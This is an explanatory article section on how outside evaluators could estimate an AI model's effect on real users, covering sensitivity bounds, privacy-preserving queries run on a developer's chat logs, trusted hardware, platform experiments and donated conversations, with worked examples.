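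*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) provides some evidence that measured differences can be a guide to unmeasured ones. It examined two large projects in which many sites repeated the same experiments. Even in these controlled replications, outcomes differed between sites in ways that the measured characteristics did not explain. But the size of the measured differences helped to predict and bound the unexplained ones. This evidence comes from sites that followed a common protocol, and a trial and everyday use usually differ more than such sites do.

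A sensible evaluator would therefore set the limit before seeing the results and report the tipping point, so that readers can apply a stricter limit. The range must also allow for sampling error, and Asiaee and colleagues recommend widening each end of the confidence interval by the largest plausible error. In the coding example, the interval was about +1 to +21 points, so an allowance of 5 points for motivation extends it to −4 and +26. Motivation would have to add 22 points to bring the estimate down to zero, but about 2 points would be enough for the interval to include zero.

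### What the raw logs would add

Access to every conversation would narrow some of these ranges. If motivation shows in how often people return or how long they persist with a hard problem, an evaluator could estimate the share of users who are motivated. If that estimate is 35 to 45 percent and motivation changes the effect by 10 points, the effect lies between +5.5 and +6.5, compared with +2 to +12 when the share is unknown. The evaluator could also investigate any modifier that proved important in the trial, instead of relying on the categories the developer had chosen in advance.

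The logs would not make the trial's estimate of the influence more precise. They would also contain no information about traits that do not show up in conversations, or about how users would have fared without the model. Even complete logs therefore could not establish δ or the right value of Λ, and a developer that ran its own trial and could read every conversation would still have to choose a limit.

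## What could be computed without the logs leaving the developer?

An evaluator can send its trial results to the developer instead of asking the developer to describe its users. This lets the evaluator use every conversation without seeing any of them. In the coding example, the results would be four effects, +20, +10, +10 and −10 points. The developer looks up the right effect for each of 250,000 conversations, averages these effects and returns the result, 11 points.

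The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit concerned with technology's effects on people, points to an existing example in drug regulation, the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System. Hospitals and insurers keep their patients' records, and researchers send queries and receive only the answers. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, suggested that AI companies could likewise run queries on researchers' behalf.

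### Why one number is enough

Outcome modelling averages τ(z), the predicted effect on someone with characteristics z, over the target population:

effect = (1/N) Σ_j τ(z_j), with j running over the conversations in the logs.

The trial supplies τ, and the logs supply only the mix of characteristics. The developer can therefore average τ over the logged conversations, and the evaluator never needs the separate shares. Because each conversation has both an experience level and a task, the average also reflects how the two occur together. The result is a single value instead of the range of +10 to +13 points that the separate totals allowed.

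Differential privacy would add very little noise to the average. The effects span 30 points, so swapping one conversation for another changes the average by at most 30/250,000, or 0.00012 points. With an epsilon of 1, the Laplace noise has a scale of about 0.0001 points. The scale is the same for a table with four entries or a million, because the table affects the noise only through the span of its effects.

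Without noise, the query could breach privacy. Someone could send a table with a 1 for one rare combination of characteristics and a 0 for every other combination, and learn from the exact answer whether anyone in the logs fitted it.

The evaluator also needs a margin of error, which depends on the mix of users. It could refit its model on 200 random resamples of its participants, send the developer all 200 tables and measure the spread of the answers. Even if all 200 answers had to share an epsilon of 1, the noise in each would have a scale of a few hundredths of a point, far below the trial's sampling error.

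Statisticians developed similar methods for hospitals that are not allowed to pool their records. Han, Shen and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Multiply Robust Federated Estimation of Targeted Average Treatment Effects*, add the average of a fitted function over the target hospital's own records to a weighted correction. The other hospitals can calculate this correction once they know the target's average characteristics. Similarly, a developer that returned the average prediction for each arm and a few ordinary averages would give an evaluator all it needs for a doubly robust estimate.

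Their method also helps when the trial recorded characteristics that the logs lack. The evaluator predicts outcomes from everything it recorded, then fits a second regression that estimates those predictions using only the characteristics also in the logs. It sends this second regression to the developer. The result is correct only if those shared characteristics include every effect modifier whose distribution differs between the trial and deployment.

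Han and colleagues compare each hospital's estimate with one from the target's patients, and give little weight to hospitals whose estimates are far from it. A developer can't use this safeguard because the logs don't record outcomes, so they can't provide an estimate to compare with the trial's.

The query also does not correct for hidden effect modifiers, and a lack of overlap between the trial and the logs can go unnoticed when the result is a single number. If the trial had no novices, the table would have no entry for the 60 percent of conversations that involve them. The developer should also return the share of conversations without an entry. The evaluator could then send two more tables, one with the lowest plausible effects in the missing entries and one with the highest, to get a range of estimates.

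The calculation also depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. *Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability* (2025) separates the assumption that the effect carries over from the assumption that outcomes do. Using a table of differences in success rates requires only the first assumption. If the ratio of success rates stays constant instead, the developer would also need to know how often users succeed without the model, which it doesn't know.

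### What the two sides have to agree on first

The evaluator and the developer need to run the same classifier, with the same model and wording, on the trial transcripts and the deployment logs so that "novice" means the same thing in both. Trial transcripts are also better for testing the questions than WildChat, which misled some of the teams in Anthropic's pilot. The evaluator can read the transcripts and knows from recruitment who the novices are.

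Once the evaluator has measured the classifier's errors, it can build the correction into the table it sends. Suppose again that the classifier recognizes 80 percent of novices and 90 percent of experts. For routine tasks, the evaluator needs entries t that average out to the true effect for each kind of person:

0.8 × t(novice) + 0.2 × t(expert) = 20

0.1 × t(novice) + 0.9 × t(expert) = 10

The solution is 22.9 for people labelled novices and 8.6 for people labelled experts. The same calculation for unfamiliar tasks gives the other two entries.

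| Task and label | Measured effect | Corrected entry | Share of logs with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, "novice" | +20 | +22.9 | 42% |
| Unfamiliar, "novice" | +10 | +15.7 | 10% |
| Routine, "expert" | +10 | +8.6 | 28% |
| Unfamiliar, "expert" | −10 | −12.9 | 20% |
| **Average over the logs** | **+10.2** | **+11.0** | |

The correction still assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on real users. Measuring the trial's effect separately for each label would give a misleading +8.5 points, because experts make up more of the people labelled "novice" in the trial than in deployment.

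The facets should be the characteristics that change the effect most, but the evaluator may not know these until the trial is over. By then the developer may have replaced the model. So the evaluator and developer should agree on the model version and dates before the trial starts, and the developer should set aside a sample of conversations from that period to label once the facets are known.

They also have to decide whether each conversation or each user counts once. To count users equally, the developer averages the entries over each person's conversations and then averages those results over people. With 100,000 users and an epsilon of 1 for differential privacy that covers all of a person's conversations, the added noise would have a scale of 0.0003 points.

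Researchers could also ask the developer for a joint table of the two or three strongest modifiers, with the number of users in each cell. The single number applies to only one trial, but the table would let other researchers check the overlap and apply their own results to the same users.

Developers have reasons to hesitate. Anthropic drew a separate sample for each study in its pilot, and would reconsider the privacy risks if several studies shared a sample or followed people over time. It also found the pilot slow and resource-intensive. A query that returns only numbers would need no manual review of free-text descriptions, though lawyers would still have to review the questions. Nicholas says companies also worry about looking bad and about competitors using chat logs to copy their products. An average effect would be of little use to a competitor, but it could still make the company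 look bad.

### Can the evaluator trust the answer?

A developer that has seen the table of effects knows which conversations lower the average. Leaving out experts' unfamiliar tasks would raise the average from 11 to 16.3 points. The omission could also be unintentional if those tasks came mostly from company accounts, which Anthropic's pilot excluded.

Whoever holds the data can choose which research to allow, as social media companies have done. Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, found that Reddit approved only about 34 percent of researchers' applications, mostly citing the study's scope or limited resources when it refused. TikTok mainly approved studies of user behaviour or the platform's benefits. The Center for Humane Technology fears that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

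Companies' current safeguards protect users from prying staff, but they don't let outsiders check the results. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) analysed conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in an "eyes-off" environment, where nobody could read the raw data. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) linked companies' use of ChatGPT to their financial accounts and reported only aggregates. Readers of both studies have to trust the description of the analysis. The second study is still a useful precedent, because an evaluator might want a developer to link its logs to outside data on outcomes.

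### Hardware that proves which program ran

Google's Provably Private Insights system relies less on trust. It uses *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor that encrypt their memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The processor can also issue a signed fingerprint of the program running inside, and any change to the program changes the fingerprint.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a phone encrypts each record and attaches an *access policy*, which lists the programs that may process the record and the privacy settings they must use. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the policy appears in a public log. A key service, itself running in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs whose fingerprints match the policy. Inside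 the protected hardware, a language model answers a question about each record, such as its topic. Another program counts the answers, adds noise and releases the totals. The system also limits how often anyone can use a record, so the operator can't average out the noise by repeating a query.

Google publishes the code, so anyone can rebuild the programs and compare the fingerprints. This lets outsiders verify, without Google's cooperation, that raw data stayed inside the hardware and that every released result had noise added.

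Google uses the system in the Recorder app on its Pixel phones to count the topics of recordings from people who have agreed to share them. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) gives an epsilon of 1 for each user. But according to Cheu and colleagues, the privacy guarantee covers each upload, so it applies to a user as a whole only if the app controls how often their phone uploads.

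The system is still small. Tandon (2026) reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that it runs only on ordinary processors, uses a model with 4 billion parameters, and handles up to about 100,000 records at a time. A sample the size of those in Anthropic's pilot would take three batches. A model that small can sort recordings by topic, but it may be poor at estimating a programmer's experience.

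Google's proof also doesn't show which question the language model was asked, which an evaluator would need to know. The access policy doesn't specify the question, because the noise protects users whatever the question is. An evaluator would want the policy to specify the model, the question and the table of effects. Otherwise the developer could run an approved program with a different question, and the fingerprint would still match.

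The hardware shows what a program did with the records it received, but it cannot prove that the logs were complete. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could feed the program fabricated records. The problem is worse for a chatbot than for a phone app, because the conversations are already on the developer's servers and the developer chooses which ones to put in. A developer could publish a fingerprint of each day's logs before it saw the evaluator's table, and the program could reject any logs that did not match it. That would prevent the developer from dropping awkward conversations later, but not from leaving them out of the logs before the fingerprint was made.

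Gascón and Raykova (2026) say in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly find ways to infer secrets from protected hardware through side effects such as timing, and that some of these attacks invalidate the hardware's guarantees. Google has therefore added a layer of cryptography in which the server adds up encrypted values and can decrypt only the total. It plans to use this for safety features on Android phones. The method would also suit an evaluator's query, which is a sum, but someone would have to look up each conversation's entry before encrypting it.

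### Experiments on the developer's platform

The effects still come from a trial of other people, however well the developer averages them. The developer could instead run an experiment on its own users, as OpenAI already does to test updates to ChatGPT. The developer could randomly assign users to versions of the model, while an outside evaluator proposed the comparison, published the analysis plan in advance and surveyed users about their outcomes.

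A randomized experiment on real users would supply the control group that the logs lack. Because the participants would be real users doing their own tasks, the evaluator would need no transport formula, and random assignment would balance hidden traits such as motivation. The evaluator could also use the experiment to check a transported estimate. For instance, it could predict from its trial that a new version raises users' success rate by 4 points, then see whether it does.

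A developer can compare two versions of a model fairly easily, but comparing a model with no model is harder because people who lose access can switch to a competitor. An alternative that leaves everyone's access in place is to remind a random half of users that the coding assistant exists. If the reminder raises the share who use it from 50 to 60 percent, and using it raises the success rate of those persuaded by 11 points, the two halves will differ by only 1.1 points. Detecting that reliably takes about 32,000 people in each group, compared with about 320 for a difference of 11 points. A popular chatbot has enough users, but everyone in the trial would have to report their outcomes, and the result would apply only to people whom a reminder can persuade, who are unlikely to be the keenest users.

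These experiments require more of a developer than any query does. It has to build the experiment, give some users a version that may be worse, and accept that an outsider may publish an unfavorable result. It also needs users' informed consent if the outcomes concern their health or relationships, and people who consent may differ from those who don't. The evaluator would still depend on the developer to assign people to groups honestly, but could use its survey to check that the groups were alike at the start.

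### Conversations that users donate

Users can also give researchers their conversations without the developer's help. The AI Observatory, a public platform created by researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions, combines seven existing collections. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* reports that it covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Anka Reuel, one of the platform's leaders, told Guo that nobody has an independent source for checking what companies publish about how people use AI.

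Other projects collect longer histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 Americans. A research company paid them for their ChatGPT and Gemini histories from July to October 2025. For *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) offered people a personal report on their year with chatbots, and 82 adults shared 48,495 conversations. The researchers kept no raw data and removed personal details, but some participants may still have hesitated to share because they feared being judged.

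When users donate their conversations, researchers can read the text, follow a person for months and ask them how things turned out. Nicholas thinks donated conversations raise few privacy concerns because the users consent, though a conversation can also contain other people's private information.

With 2,626 randomly chosen users, an evaluator could estimate the share of novices to within about 2 percentage points, but people who donate their logs are not randomly chosen. If novices did 60 percent of all tasks but only 40 percent of donors' tasks, the estimated effect in the coding example would be 7.3 points instead of 11. Conversations shared through public links are also not a random sample. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 of them, and people probably share the ones they find impressive or funny.

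Donations work better when combined with a developer's figures. If the developer publishes only the separate shares of novices and routine tasks, the evaluator can use donors' histories to estimate how often novices bring routine tasks, then weight the donors to match the published shares. In the coding example, this gives the correct effect of 11 points if donors choose tasks as other users at the same skill level do.

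An evaluator could also ask trial participants to donate their past conversations before random assignment. The classifier could then label pre-trial text from participants in both arms. These histories would show which tasks participants normally use a model for, including tasks they might withhold from the trial.

Finally, an evaluator could average its table of effects over the donated conversations and compare the result with the developer's answer. If the evaluator got 11 points and the developer reported 16, the evaluator would have good reason to ask which accounts the developer had left out, though the gap might only be due to differences between donors and other users.
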